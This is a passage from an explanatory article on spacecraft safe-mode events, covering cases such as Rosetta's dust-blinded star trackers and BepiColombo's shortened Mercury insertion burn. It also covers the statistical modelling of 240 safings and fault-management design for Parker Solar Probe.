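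Engineers had discussed the dust problem before the encounter but had not expected it to be a major constraint, according to *Past and Future Comet Missions* (2022). They had worried more that gas would push Rosetta off its predicted path and leave its instruments pointing at the wrong place. In *Rosetta*, a set of ESA slides, Küppers describes how a working group made a best guess of the comet's activity months ahead and kept a more cautious route in reserve. Measurements then showed much less gas pressure than the plans allowed for. The teams were discussing more demanding routes when the dust stopped them.

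Rosetta had already come very close to entering safe mode on 14 February 2015, when it flew 6 kilometres above the comet's surface and its star trackers lost track of the stars for a few hours. The team took precautions for the next close flyby, on 28 March, at about 14 kilometres.

Martin, Taylor and colleagues (2015) report in *Rosetta mission status* that Rosetta's star trackers began having difficulty 50 kilometres from the comet and failed completely at 23 kilometres. According to Küppers, only a few percent of the objects in a tracker's image were stars. Both trackers behaved the same way, so the spare did not help. For about 24 hours Rosetta estimated its attitude from gyroscopes alone. The errors accumulated, the main antenna drifted away from Earth, and ground stations recorded a large drop in signal.

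The trackers recovered when Rosetta was 75 kilometres away, and the antenna turned back to Earth. But the trackers then locked onto dust again. An onboard check that compared the trackers with the gyroscopes tripped twice, and the second time it put Rosetta into safe mode. ESA says the team brought the craft back to normal by the next day.

By then Rosetta was leaving the comet. It had stopped flying closed orbits in February and needed regular thruster burns to stay nearby, so a safe mode could mean a missed burn (Lakdawalla, 2015, *Rosetta update*). Rosetta drifted about 400 kilometres away before turning back on 1 April, and was 140 kilometres away on 8 April. It was unlikely to lose the comet because the speeds were low.

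### A year at arm's length

The larger loss came afterwards, when the team gave up its planned close flybys. ESA called the result a "complete replanning". If gas spreads out freely, its density falls with the square of the distance, so the gas around Rosetta at 140 kilometres would have been only about a seventy-fifth as dense as at 16 kilometres from the comet's centre. Photographs would show roughly a ninth of the detail.

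Before the accident, the team fixed the trajectory for each four-month period four months before it began. Küppers says they quickly concluded that nobody could predict that far ahead which routes would be safe around the time of the comet's closest approach to the Sun. They switched to a much shorter planning cycle, and by the summer they were planning parts of the route three or four days at a time. In each cycle they checked how many false stars the trackers were registering. If the trackers were near their limit, they moved Rosetta further from the comet.

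Muñoz, Companys and colleagues (2017), in *Rosetta Navigation during the End of Mission Phase*, say that Rosetta could move closer again only well after the comet passed the Sun in August 2015. The spacecraft returned to 12 kilometres from the comet in March 2016. For most of a year, including the comet's most active months, Rosetta had to observe from further away than its scientists wanted.

Safe mode was only partly to blame for this. The safing and the missed burn took Rosetta away for about ten days, but the dust would have limited its approach even if the software had never reacted. *Operating Spacecraft Around Comets* (2022) attributes the navigation problems to trackers that could not filter out dust, rather than to the force of gas or dust on the craft. Better dust filtering in the trackers, rather than different limits on the monitors, would have prevented most of the loss.

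*Rosetta Alice Ultraviolet Spectrograph Flight Operations and Lessons Learned* (2017) reports that the team usually kept a healthy distance from the comet because another safing might endanger the whole mission. That caution looks reasonable given what happened on 28 May 2016, when Rosetta was circling only 7 kilometres from the comet's centre and its trackers lost their stars again. The spacecraft entered safe mode with no way to measure its absolute attitude, and Earth received no signal for about 24 hours. According to ESA, the trackers were stuck in a mode that needed a command from the ground, so controllers had to send commands without knowing whether the spacecraft could receive them. The fallback depended on the equipment that had failed, as it had with SOHO's stopped gyroscope.

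Yet Muñoz and colleagues note that those low orbits also produced the mission's only detection of krypton and xenon at the comet. The detection shows the kind of finding Rosetta might have missed by keeping its distance in 2015, although nobody can say what it would have found closer in.

### Fuel as a hidden cost

A safing that interrupts few observations can still shorten a mission by using up fuel. ESA's Mars Express, which has orbited Mars since 2003, uses thrusters when it turns to find the Sun in safe mode. ESA has estimated that one safing and the turn that follows use about as much fuel as six months of normal operations.

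Mars Express entered safe mode several times between August and October 2011 because of trouble with the memory unit that held its data and commands. ESA suspended observations, and operators then changed how they sent commands so that the craft relied much less on that unit. According to ESA, each pair of safings used about a year's worth of fuel. The mission would lose that year of science only if it ran out of fuel before something else broke. NEAR's loss of 29 kilograms of fuel was easier to account for because it came out of the reserve for a rendezvous with a fixed date.

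### Which triggers were justified?

| Mission and date | Trigger | Time out | Science lost | Change made | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassini, November 2010 | Flipped bit corrupted a command | 22 days | All data from one Titan flyby, with 53 more planned | Recorder's automatic repair disabled for the repeat software load | Real fault, probably harmless; cause unknown |
| Dawn, September 2014 | Probable radiation hit stopped the engine; antenna then drifted | 4 days | None dropped; first observing orbit about a month late | Switched to another engine and controller | Real hazard to the schedule and radio link |
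| Rosetta, March 2015 | Star trackers locked onto dust | About 1 day in safe mode, 10 days to return to 140 km | Planned close flybys; most of a year at greater distance | Shorter planning cycle, distance set by tracker performance | Real hazard |
| New Horizons, July 2015 | Two jobs overloaded the main computer | 3 days | 30 observations | The two jobs kept apart; encounter mode for the flyby | Real fault, harmless |
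| Juno, October 2016 | Software monitor restarted the computer | 6 days | All data from one pass of Jupiter | Software update for one instrument's data | Unsettled |

None of the five safings was clearly a false trigger like the one that stopped NEAR's engine. Something had gone wrong on Cassini and New Horizons, but in each case the spare computer took over and engineers found no lasting damage. Those two safings could still have been sensible, because right after a computer reset the software has no way to distinguish a flipped bit from the start of a hardware failure.

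Rosetta's alarm was justified even though its star trackers' readings were false. The craft really was losing track of its attitude and had already turned its antenna away from Earth. The check that raised the alarm compared two different kinds of sensor, as Hogan's guidelines recommend.

Dawn probably lost little thrust to its first safing, since the engine had already stopped. Software that switched engines automatically might have saved some of the 95 hours, but it would also have had to handle the drifting antenna. For Juno, NASA's early statements said which monitor acted but not whether the computer would have recovered without a restart, so the case could belong in any of the three classes.

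### Why days lost are a poor measure

The number of days a spacecraft spent in safe mode was a poor guide to how much science it lost. Cassini was in safe mode the longest but missed only one of its many flybys. Rosetta had the most lasting loss, though it was in safe mode for only about a day. Juno lost as much science in six days as it would have in 53, provided the longer period still included only one pass.

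The length of a delay also depends on the plan it is measured against, as Dawn's "month" shows. Counting observations avoids that problem but gives a distant snapshot the same weight as a close-up. BBC News reported that New Horizons lost 6% of the observations scheduled between 4 and 16 July. In a statement reposted by the Vatican Observatory, NASA said the 30 lost observations represented less than 1% of the total science the team hoped to collect in the same period. If 30 observations were 6% of the total, about 500 were scheduled. Both percentages can be right if the team valued the lost observations at less than a sixth of the average, which is plausible for pictures taken more than 8 million kilometres from Pluto.

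The amount of data is no better a guide to the scientific loss. In Pitesky's plan for the Titan flyby, the camera would have recorded 845 megabits, over a quarter of the total, although it would mostly have been looking for clouds while the spacecraft was pointed for another instrument. The magnetometer needed only 94 megabits for its measurements over the south pole.

Rosetta's loss is even harder to quantify because the spacecraft kept collecting data throughout. *Solar Wind Protons in the Diamagnetic Cavity at Comet 67P/Churyumov‐Gerasimenko* notes that Rosetta had to stay further away when the comet was more active, which makes the measurements difficult to interpret because a change in a reading could come from the comet or from Rosetta's own movement.

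NASA's figure for New Horizons is the best published measure among these cases because it weights observations by their value, but the statement does not explain the weights, so other missions cannot apply them and outsiders cannot check them. The team that lost the observations also had a reason to make the loss sound small. A more useful record would list each lost observation and later note whether the mission repeated it, repeated it less well or never got another chance. Cassini's planners already had the list needed to start such a record, since their Titan plan gives every observation with its start time and instrument.

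## The 2018 count of 240 safe-mode events

Individual cases show how a safing can harm a mission, but mission planners also need to know how many to expect and how long each will last. This matters most for spacecraft with electric engines, such as Dawn, which have to thrust for weeks or months at a time. If safe mode turns the engine off during one of these periods, engineers call it a missed-thrust event.

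Planners used to rely on engineering experience to allow for such losses. In 2018 Travis Imken and three colleagues at JPL published *Modeling Spacecraft Safe Mode Events*, the first statistical study of safe-mode events on interplanetary spacecraft. NASA was then preparing to send Psyche, a spacecraft with electric engines, to an asteroid, and was considering a new Mars orbiter that might also use electric engines.

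### What went into the database

Imken's team collected 240 safings from 21 craft, using records from JPL, two other NASA centres and APL. Each entry gives the date and, where the records allow, the cause and the recovery timeline. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, by Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, lists all 21 craft. The oldest is Galileo, and the others include Cassini, Dawn, Juno, New Horizons and Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. The list doesn't include Voyager, NEAR or any European or Japanese craft, so the count leaves out SOHO's three safings in one night and Rosetta's trouble with dust. For four of the Mars missions, including Mars Polar Lander, the count covers only the cruise to Mars.

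Many of the 240 entries are incomplete. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) had about 180 usable intervals between safings and about 120 usable recovery times. It also excludes all of Galileo's recovery times and all cascades, in which a spacecraft enters safe mode again before its team has finished recovering from the previous event.

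### Causes and mission phases

The database sorts causes into environment, hardware, operations, software and unknown. It has four mission phases, with cruise and orbit each divided into the primary mission and any extension. Pujari plots the number of events in each category on a bar chart but does not give the counts in the text, which focuses on how the categories relate to one another.

Among the events with a usable interval, Pujari found that the cause of a safing was related to the mission's destination and size, each with a p-value below 0.001. Among the events with a usable recovery time, neither association met Pujari's 1% significance threshold, but one between cause and phase did. Both sets come from the same database, so the results seem to depend on which events have complete records.

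Pujari concludes that destination plays the largest role in safing, but the tests can't support this because they compare the labels with each other and don't use the times. The table of missions also wrongly lists Deep Impact as having electric propulsion and Deep Space 1, which flew to test an ion engine, as having none. If the analysis used those labels, Dawn is the only craft it correctly counts as electric.

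Many of the safings with unknown causes came within about 100 days of the previous safing, while the rest were spread over intervals of up to about 700 days. Pujari recommends further research into this odd pattern. Some may have been repeats of a fault that the team never found, as with Galileo's early resets, but the published data aren't enough to confirm this.

The database has no separate phase for flybys and other encounters, so it can't easily show whether safings are more common around them.

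### The Weibull distribution

Imken's team found that a Weibull distribution described both the intervals and the recovery times well. Engineers often use this curve for the time until something fails. The probability that an event has not yet happened by time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*θ*)^*β*]

The scale, *θ*, stretches or shrinks the curve in time. Whatever the shape, about 63% of events have happened by time *θ*. The shape, *β*, determines how the chance of an event on any given day changes over time. If *β* is 1, the chance stays constant, and the curve is called exponential. If *β* is above 1, the chance rises, as it does for parts that wear out. If *β* is below 1, the chance falls.

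Pujari and colleagues give the following fits. The medians follow from the formula.

| | Shape *β* | Scale *θ* | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between safings | 0.867 | 228 days | 149 days | 245 days |
| Recovery time | 1.144 | 59 hours | 43 hours | 56 hours |

The probability of at least one safing within 200 days is 59%. Dividing 200 by 228 and raising the result to the power 0.867 gives 0.893, so the probability of no safing is exp(−0.893), or 41%. A craft has about a 22% chance of going a year without one.

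On average, a spacecraft loses 56 hours in every 245 days, or about 1% of its time. This doesn't include the time before anyone on Earth notices that it has entered safe mode, or the time needed to restart normal work afterwards.

### What a shape below 1 means

The shape parameter of 0.867 means a craft is most likely to enter safe mode again soon after its last safing. According to the fit, the chance is about 0.6% per day ten days after a safing and about 0.35% per day after 400 days. The count of days restarts at every safing, so this decline doesn't mean that craft become more reliable as they age.

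One possible reason is that some recoveries leave the underlying fault in place. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, for example, entered safe mode four times in seven months. But the same pattern would appear if some craft were more prone to safe mode than others, even if the risk on each craft never changed. The short intervals would come mostly from the craft that enter safe mode often, and the long ones from the rest.

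Pujari also fitted a mixture of two Weibull curves to the intervals. One had a scale of 434 days and the other 80 days, and both had shapes above 1, so neither showed a falling risk. The single curve did better on a standard score that penalises extra parameters, but only by 1.3 points, which is weak evidence. Pujari considers it inconclusive whether the risk falls.

The sample is also small, at 180 intervals. The usual margin of error for the shape parameter runs from about 0.77 to 0.97, and the true uncertainty is larger because events on the same craft are not independent. The difference from 1 hardly matters for many purposes, since an exponential curve with the same mean gives a 56% chance of a safe-mode event within 200 days instead of 59%.

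### A simulated Mars orbiter

Pujari and colleagues used the fits to simulate a six-year mission by the proposed Mars orbiter. The program draws a random time until the first safing and adds a delay before controllers discover the event, assuming one contact every three days. It then draws a random recovery time and adds 12 hours to restore normal operations. It repeats these steps until the six years are over and adds up the lost time. The team ran the simulation a million times with each of three models. The mixed model uses two Weibull curves for recovery times. The third model, a Gaussian process, is a machine-learning method that bases its predictions on features such as the mission's destination and size.

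Planners usually design for a bad case, not an average one. The table shows the 99.7th percentile for each quantity, a level that only 3 in 1,000 results exceed.

| | Single Weibull | Mixed Weibull | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safings | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Length of one outage | 12.9 days | 12.6 days | 17.7 days |
| Total time out | 82 days | 83 days | 85 days |
| Share of the mission | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

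An average mission would do much better. At one safing every 245 days, the orbiter would have about nine in six years. With a contact every three days, a safing would go unnoticed for an average of a day and a half. Adding the 56-hour recovery and the 12 hours of restoration gives about 4.3 days per safing, or 1.8% of the mission. The wait for contact and the restoration nearly double the time lost to recovery alone. Daily contact would shorten the average outage by a day, almost a quarter of the lost time, without any change to the spacecraft. Pujari and colleagues suggest more frequent contact as one option, though it would require more antenna time and staff.

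The three models' close agreement on total time out is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three were fitted to the same events and the Gaussian process reached a similar total by predicting fewer but longer outages. The Gaussian process also predicted individual intervals poorly, with a typical error of about 263 days on those held back for testing. Guessing the average every time would give an error of about 283 days if the single Weibull fit is right, so knowing a mission's destination, size and other features helped very little. The model predicted recovery times somewhat better, but only about 24 were available for testing.

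The simulation also assumes that lost time doesn't delay the orbiter's arrival. This is optimistic for a craft with electric propulsion. On Dawn, 95 hours without thrust delayed the first observing orbit by about a month. Pujari and colleagues acknowledge that a day of missed thrust can delay arrival by more than a day.

### Long recoveries that the model does not predict

Pujari and colleagues had not yet checked the simulations against past missions, partly because nearly every spacecraft in the database has at least one event with an incomplete recovery record. Outages that NASA reported publicly allow a rough check.

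Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter spent more than three months in safe mode in 2009, while the longest single outage in the simulations, under any of the three models, was about 40 days. Cassini took 22 days to recover in 2010, and the single Weibull fit gives a recovery that long a probability of roughly 1 in 200,000. Both craft are in the database, so the analysis either left out these recovery times or counted only part of each. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's team chose to stay in safe mode while it removed a dangerous flaw, and Cassini's team waited for a prepared command sequence. An analyst might therefore not count all that time as recovery, even though the instruments were off throughout.

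Galileo's recoveries were also long. One in 1990 took 23 days and one in 1991 took 31. Adding just these two to the 120 usable times would raise the mean from 56 hours to about 66. They could arguably be left out because Galileo's team was doing some of the steps for the first time in flight, but a new mission's team may well have to do the same.

These omissions matter most for the 99.7th percentile, because a few very long outages can make up most of the outage time in a bad mission. Excluding cascades probably also makes the fit too optimistic. The simulation checks whether a new safing falls within the previous outage, but it treats the two events as independent. On SOHO, a mistake during the first recovery led directly to the next safing.

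Other flaws lead to overestimates. Pujari notes that teams rarely record the exact end of a recovery, so the listed times are usually too long. The analysis also leaves out the time between a spacecraft's last safing and the end of its mission, or the present day if it is still flying, which makes safings look more frequent than they are.

Outsiders can't correct for any of this because the published papers don't link results to named missions, though some missions can be identified from their descriptions. Pujari and colleagues report a mean of 276 days between safings for an unnamed craft, almost certainly Dawn, that was then using electric propulsion. They report a mean of 186 days for an unnamed Mars craft, which took an average of 76 hours to recover. These differences suggest that planners should look for a similar past mission before relying on the overall average.

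### Planning for missed thrust

Several researchers have used the 2018 results to plan routes for spacecraft with electric propulsion. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) simulates a one-year flight to Venus with the engine always on. In the simulation, one missed-thrust event is the most likely outcome, and two are more likely than none. A route that allows for only one such event is therefore a poor choice for a long flight.

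Engineers often design the most efficient route first, then check what happens if the engine stops at different points. They add spare propellant, plan to run the engine for less of the time, or insert coasting periods when the craft can catch up. Dawn and Psyche both used margins of this kind. Sinha and Beeson (2025), in *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events*, warn that such fixes can be wasteful and can move the weak point to another part of the route.

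In one simulation, a craft flies to an orbit near the Moon in 225 days, using 2,038 kilograms of propellant. If an outage stops its thrust for 60 hours near the start, a recalculated route gets it there five days earlier but uses 8 kilograms more propellant. The effect is small because the outage comes early and the craft has time and propellant to spare. The same outage just before a flyby might leave the craft with no way to reach its target.

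The alternative is to consider outages while choosing the route. A computer plans the intended path together with the paths the craft would follow if its engine stopped at selected points, and rejects any plan that doesn't leave a way to recover. *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events* (2025) describes a version that controls how long the craft can coast and still reach its destination. Simulating more outages makes the calculations harder. Sinha and Beeson allow for at most one outage per mission, a limit they justify with data from real missions. But under the 2018 fit, a craft would have more than a one-in-four chance of at least two safe-mode events in 225 days, though not all of them would interrupt a burn.

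In *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors*, Shrivastava and Oguri (2026) allow for any number of outages. They treat the craft as switching at random between normal operation and safe mode, and calculate thruster commands that keep it near its planned orbit despite the interruptions. In their simulations of orbits near the Moon and Saturn's moon Enceladus, the craft recovered every time and stayed within its limits. They assume that the risk of a safing doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened, citing Imken's finding that an exponential curve also fits the data well. If safings cluster, the method will underestimate the chance of a second outage soon after the first.

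A larger or more recent set of safe-mode events would help settle that question. *Reliability analysis of deep space satellites launched 1991–2020* (2024) covers later craft, but it measures how long satellites keep working, not how often they enter safe mode.

### Why the database gives no false-trigger rate

None of the published categories records whether a craft needed to enter safe mode, so nobody can calculate from them what share of the safings were false triggers. The same kind of cause can lead to both necessary and unnecessary safings. A particle strike put Dawn into safe mode needlessly in 2008, while another in 2014 had stopped its engine, and both would count as environmental. An operator's mistake can likewise cause a false alarm or put the craft in real danger.

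To identify the false triggers among the 240 events, engineers would have to judge what would have happened if each craft had carried on. This is sometimes clear, as when a sensor gave a wrong reading and everything else was healthy, but it may never be clear after a computer reset. A useful classification would therefore need an "uncertain" category, and the false-trigger rate would be a range.

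The database does provide a typical value for *C*, the time lost to one safing, in the rule that safing is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/(*sL*). With 1,000 days of a mission left and a contact every three days, the average outage of 4.3 days gives a threshold of 0.43%, if safing always works and an ignored fault would end the mission. To compare *p* with that threshold, an engineer also needs to know how often alarms are real, which the database can't show.

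It can't provide a rate of missed hazards either, because a craft that fails without safing leaves no entry.

### Software failures that simple monitors miss

In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (2024), Prokop, a software specialist at NASA, studied 55 serious failures between 1962 and 2023, whether or not they set off an alarm. Of these, 49 were in aerospace and the rest were in medicine and commercial services. Each one killed or injured people, ended a mission, disrupted a service or came close to doing serious harm.

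In 85% of the incidents the software kept running but did the wrong thing, and in the other 15% it stopped producing output. A stop is much easier to detect, because a timer can trip when the computer fails to reset it. Software that produces wrong output may keep resetting that timer on schedule. Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, could have been running without interruption when it cut the engines. To catch this kind of error, a monitor needs an independent way to determine what the output should be.

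Restarting the computer seldom helps in such cases. Of the 47 incidents with wrong output, Prokop lists only one that a reboot would have fixed, the 1991 failure of a Patriot missile battery to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. A rounding error in the battery's timekeeping had grown as the system ran, and a restart would have cleared it. In most of the other cases, the software would have restarted with the same faulty instructions or data.

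Two lunar landing attempts show how protective measures can make matters worse. The Israeli lander Beresheet crashed in 2019 after computer reboots shut down its engine during the descent. In 2023, the Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander after the software treated altitude data as invalid during the descent. Rejecting a sensor that seems faulty is normally sensible, but a lander can't descend safely without altitude data.

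Prokop also found that extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents, though the figure is given elsewhere as 36%. The missing code would have handled situations that the designers had not foreseen or had not understood well enough. Ordinary tests often miss such gaps because they check existing code against the conditions designers expected. Prokop therefore recommends setting aside time to test with unexpected conditions.

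The 85% figure applies only to serious incidents. A computer freeze that a timer detects and a restart fixes will rarely be serious enough to make the list. Wrong output may dominate partly because engineers already have good protection against missing output. Prokop's data therefore show which kind of failure tends to get past monitors, but not how often monitors miss a hazard.

For wrong software output, Prokop recommends independent monitoring, a way for people to override the software, and a simple backup written to different requirements. Prokop also recommends safe mode to restore power and communication or save fuel, but it can help only if a monitor or a person has noticed that something is wrong.

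## Parker Solar Probe to BepiColombo, 2018–2026: protection with less help from Earth

A spacecraft in safe mode can usually wait weeks for help. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which has flown repeatedly through the Sun's outer atmosphere since 2018, can't wait so passively, because almost everything else on the craft has to stay in the shadow, or umbra, of the heat shield at its front. If the craft tilts too far, direct sunlight hits unprotected equipment. It is also out of contact with Earth during many of its close passes, so it has to correct its own faults.

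### How Parker's engineers ranked faults

*Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes how APL, which also built NEAR, prepared for this. Within 0.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, the craft must keep everything in shadow except the shield, the solar panels, the sensors that detect the edge of the Sun, and parts of two instruments. It must also control its attitude, the angle of the panels and their cooling system without interruption.

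The engineers began with a failure modes and effects analysis. They listed the ways each component could fail, then traced the worst effect of each failure on the component, its subsystem and the mission. For Parker, they also asked whether and how each failure could expose the craft to direct sunlight.

| Severity | Worst effect of the failure |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Serious injury, death or loss of the spacecraft |
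| 2, critical | Loss of three or more mission objectives |
| 3, significant | Loss of any mission objective |
| 4, minor | Little or no loss |

The top two grades have variants. An R marks identical spares that would cause that level of harm only if all of them failed. An S marks a failure in a monitoring system that could make it miss a hazard. No letter marks a monitor that trips when nothing is wrong, so a false trigger would have to be graded by the damage it did. Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, count false triggers as monitor failures in their own right.

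Designers can't tell from a severity grade how to handle a fault, so the team added columns on detection and response. For each failure they recorded whether it was observable, which data would reveal it, who or what would respond, and how long detection and repair would take. Some faults got a dedicated monitor, others were detectable without one, and for a few the team accepted the risk.

This kind of analysis normally considers one failure at a time, so it can't reveal combinations like the one that drained Mars Global Surveyor's batteries. Parker's engineers also asked what would happen if a component stopped receiving its power, timing signal or data, and in a very few cases they examined two failures together.

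The engineers then sorted the whole list again by effect instead of by component, because the spacecraft can detect only symptoms, and one symptom can have many causes. With the causes of each symptom listed together, they could choose a response that suited every cause and check that they hadn't left any out.

### Three working levels and three safe modes

If Parker's software can trace a fault to one subsystem, it handles the fault there and the spacecraft keeps working. Parker's normal mode has three levels, which depend on factors such as battery charge and whether the spacecraft has full attitude control. These levels let it lose some capability in the middle of a solar pass and still take measurements, which engineers call graceful degradation.

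Nine conditions are too dangerous for a local repair, and each triggers one of three safe modes. These conditions can arise from faults that nobody identified in advance, so the response has to work without a diagnosis.

| Safe mode | Conditions that trigger it |
|---|---|
| Solar array | Wrong attitude far from the Sun; a warning that sunlight may reach protected parts; too hot; too cold; too little light; too much light; low battery |
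| Standby | A processor that cycles too often |
| Earth acquisition | The command-loss timer runs out |

The separate response for a processor that keeps restarting matters because more restarts may not help, as Spirit's team learned in 2004. Parker can also leave its solar-array safe mode by itself once its readings meet set limits, whereas Galileo waited after a safing for people to send a new sequence. Parker's designers had to provide a way to resume work because the mission takes its main measurements within a quarter of Earth's distance from the Sun, and a craft that survived each pass with its instruments off would return very little data.

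On 24 December 2024 Parker passed about 6.1 million kilometres above the Sun's surface, closer than any earlier spacecraft, and two days later APL received a tone confirming that it was healthy. The pass was good evidence that the heat shield and normal attitude control worked, but weaker evidence for the safe modes, because a healthy craft doesn't use them.

### Juno and MAVEN

Juno's electronics also have to work in a hostile place, the radiation belts around Jupiter. On 4 April 2025, Juno entered safe mode about an hour before its 71st close pass, and again 45 minutes after the pass. NASA said Juno both times restarted its computer, switched off non-essential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, as designed. By NASA's count, these were the third and fourth unexpected safings since Juno arrived in 2016.

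Those four safings affected three of 71 passes, a low rate of about 4%. Counting only the first safing on each affected orbit, two of the three came within a day of closest approach, where Juno spends only a small part of its time. Responses like Parker's, which let the craft resume work on its own, would be most useful there but also hardest to justify, because radiation can permanently damage a computer as well as flip a bit.

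In February 2022, MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that studies the upper atmosphere of Mars, could not reliably determine its orientation from its two identical gyroscope units. The software restarted the main computer and then switched to the backup, which could read one of the units. MAVEN entered safe mode, and its engineers kept it out of normal service for about three months. They were already writing software that would let it find its orientation from the stars alone, because the gyroscopes were wearing out. They finished the software early, and MAVEN returned to full operations on 28 May.

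This was also graceful degradation, although people designed it after launch and the spacecraft had to wait for it. Software put the spacecraft into safe mode, but the outage was long partly because engineers chose not to resume work with gyroscopes they no longer trusted. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's long outage in 2009 was also partly by choice.

On 6 December 2025 MAVEN passed behind Mars with every system apparently normal, and NASA's antennas received no signal when it should have reappeared. A fragment of tracking data recovered later suggested that the spacecraft was rotating unexpectedly when it emerged and that its orbit might have changed. In January 2026 NASA said the spacecraft was very unlikely to be recovered.

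If MAVEN was indeed rotating, its protection had failed at the most basic job of safe mode. The trouble started while the spacecraft was out of sight of Earth, and the data that would identify the cause may exist only on board MAVEN, which nobody can contact.

### Lunar Trailblazer and two problems at Mars

NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, a small orbiter meant to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025, and its operators lost contact with it the next day. Limited data indicated that the solar panels were not facing the Sun properly, which ran down the batteries. Observers on the ground found the craft spinning slowly. The team kept listening for months, hoping, as SOHO's engineers had in 1998, that the craft's changing position would bring more light onto the panels, but this time no signal came. NASA ended the mission on 31 July.

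The Moon is little more than a light-second away, so the signal delay that makes autonomy necessary at Jupiter hardly applied. Battery life was the main constraint, because a small craft that can't find the Sun has only hours in which anyone can help.

On 19 November 2026, NASA (2026) announced that its teams were investigating separate technical issues on two long-serving craft, the Perseverance rover and Mars Odyssey, an orbiter launched in 2001. Mars orbiters relay data between the rovers and Earth, so an orbiter's outage can also restrict what a healthy rover does.

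### BepiColombo's burn ends early

Two days after that announcement, the European and Japanese mission BepiColombo reached Mercury. A transfer module with ion engines had carried its two joined science orbiters, ESA's Mercury Planetary Orbiter and JAXA's Mio, from Earth. The module separated on 3 September, according to ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* (2026), leaving the braking to the European orbiter's chemical thrusters.

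Emily B (2026), in *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*, recounts how an electrical fault cut the power of BepiColombo's transfer module during an ion-engine burn on 26 April 2024. Engineers restored power to about 90% of its earlier level, but had to choose a new route that took 11 months longer.

On 21 November 2026, BepiColombo turned into position for braking and lost contact with Earth, as its controllers expected. *BepiColombo Enters Orbit Around Mercury Despite “Software Glitch”* (Parsonson, 2026) puts the turn at 16:51 UTC and the start of the burn at 18:24, about 635 kilometres above Mercury's surface. Four thrusters were supposed to fire for 37 minutes.

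BepiColombo's signal came back earlier than expected and showed that the spacecraft was in safe mode, according to WinFuture's *BepiColombo meldet Probleme* (2026). Controllers in Darmstadt didn't yet know whether it had entered orbit around Mercury or flown past the planet. They confirmed its capture at midnight UTC, more than five and a half hours after ignition.

BepiColombo had achieved about 77% of the planned change in speed when the burn stopped. WinFuture reports that the burn lasted 28 minutes, which is consistent with that figure, since 77% of the planned 37 minutes is 28.5. The craft now takes 75 hours to circle Mercury instead of 58, and the highest point of its orbit is about 10,000 kilometres further out than planned.

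### Why 77% was enough

Cassini, which arrived at Saturn much faster, needed 78 minutes of its 96-minute burn to be captured. If its engine had stopped 77% of the way through, the burn would have been about four minutes too short for capture.

BepiColombo had spent eight years shedding speed with its ion engines and nine planetary flybys. It arrived so slowly that Mercury's gravity would have held it temporarily without a burn, as GeekRadar's *BepiColombo’s braking burn fell short. Its new orbit takes 17 hours longer* (2026) explains. The burn only had to make the capture last. Engineers call this technique weak stability capture, and ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* describes this as its first use at another planet, after several missions to the Moon.

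The published figures allow a rough check, if one assumes that all the braking happened at once at a height of 635 kilometres. Mercury's escape speed at that height is about 3.786 kilometres per second. A 58-hour orbit needs a speed of 3.684 there, and a 75-hour orbit 3.700. The missing 23% of the burn would therefore have slowed BepiColombo by about 16 metres per second, and the whole burn by about 70. That puts its speed before braking at about 3.754 kilometres per second, some 30 metres per second below escape speed.

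Left alone, the spacecraft would have swung out to roughly 180,000 kilometres, where the Sun's gravity could have pulled it away from Mercury. Suppose another craft arrived on a faster route, still moving at 2 kilometres per second relative to Mercury when far from the planet.

| | BepiColombo | Faster arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | 3.75 km/s | 4.28 km/s |
| Braking needed for a 58-hour orbit | 70 m/s | 600 m/s |
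| Speed after 77% of the braking | 3.70 km/s | 3.82 km/s |
| Result (escape speed is 3.79 km/s) | A 75-hour orbit | Flies past Mercury |

The faster craft would have lost its orbit if the same software fault had occurred at the same point in the burn. BepiColombo's route had reduced *C*, the cost of stopping in the rule for when to stop, before anyone wrote fault protection for the burn.

The controllers still had reason to worry. The flight operations director, Ignacio Tanco, said that the team could have corrected a flyby, but that this would have used a lot of propellant and made a scientifically useful orbit harder to reach. The controllers also needed tracking data to be sure that the craft had pointed the right way while it fired.

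### The cause, and the burns still to come

WinFuture traces the shutdown to a timing mismatch between the craft's attitude-control and thruster-control software. The mismatch produced an unusually strong command. The craft was using this software configuration for the first time, because it could do so only after the transfer module had separated. ESA and the manufacturer, Airbus, are still investigating.

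The fault was real, but it was in the software, not the thrusters. Whether stopping was the right response depends on what that command would have done. If it would have turned the craft off course while the thrusters were firing, stopping saved propellant and perhaps the mission. If the command would have done no harm, the shutdown was closer to NEAR's in 1998, when a brief jolt stopped a healthy engine. In either case, people on Earth could not have made the decision, because a message there and back took about 20 minutes and the craft was out of contact anyway.

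The shortfall is easier to make up because the burn was only one of many. Braking works best close to Mercury, where the craft moves fastest, and a single long burn would continue well past that point. In *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026), flight dynamics manager Frank Budnik says that with fewer burns the craft would run short of propellant because of this "gravity loss". Several short burns also let navigators measure the orbit before each one. They have now enlarged the remaining burns to compensate, without adding any.

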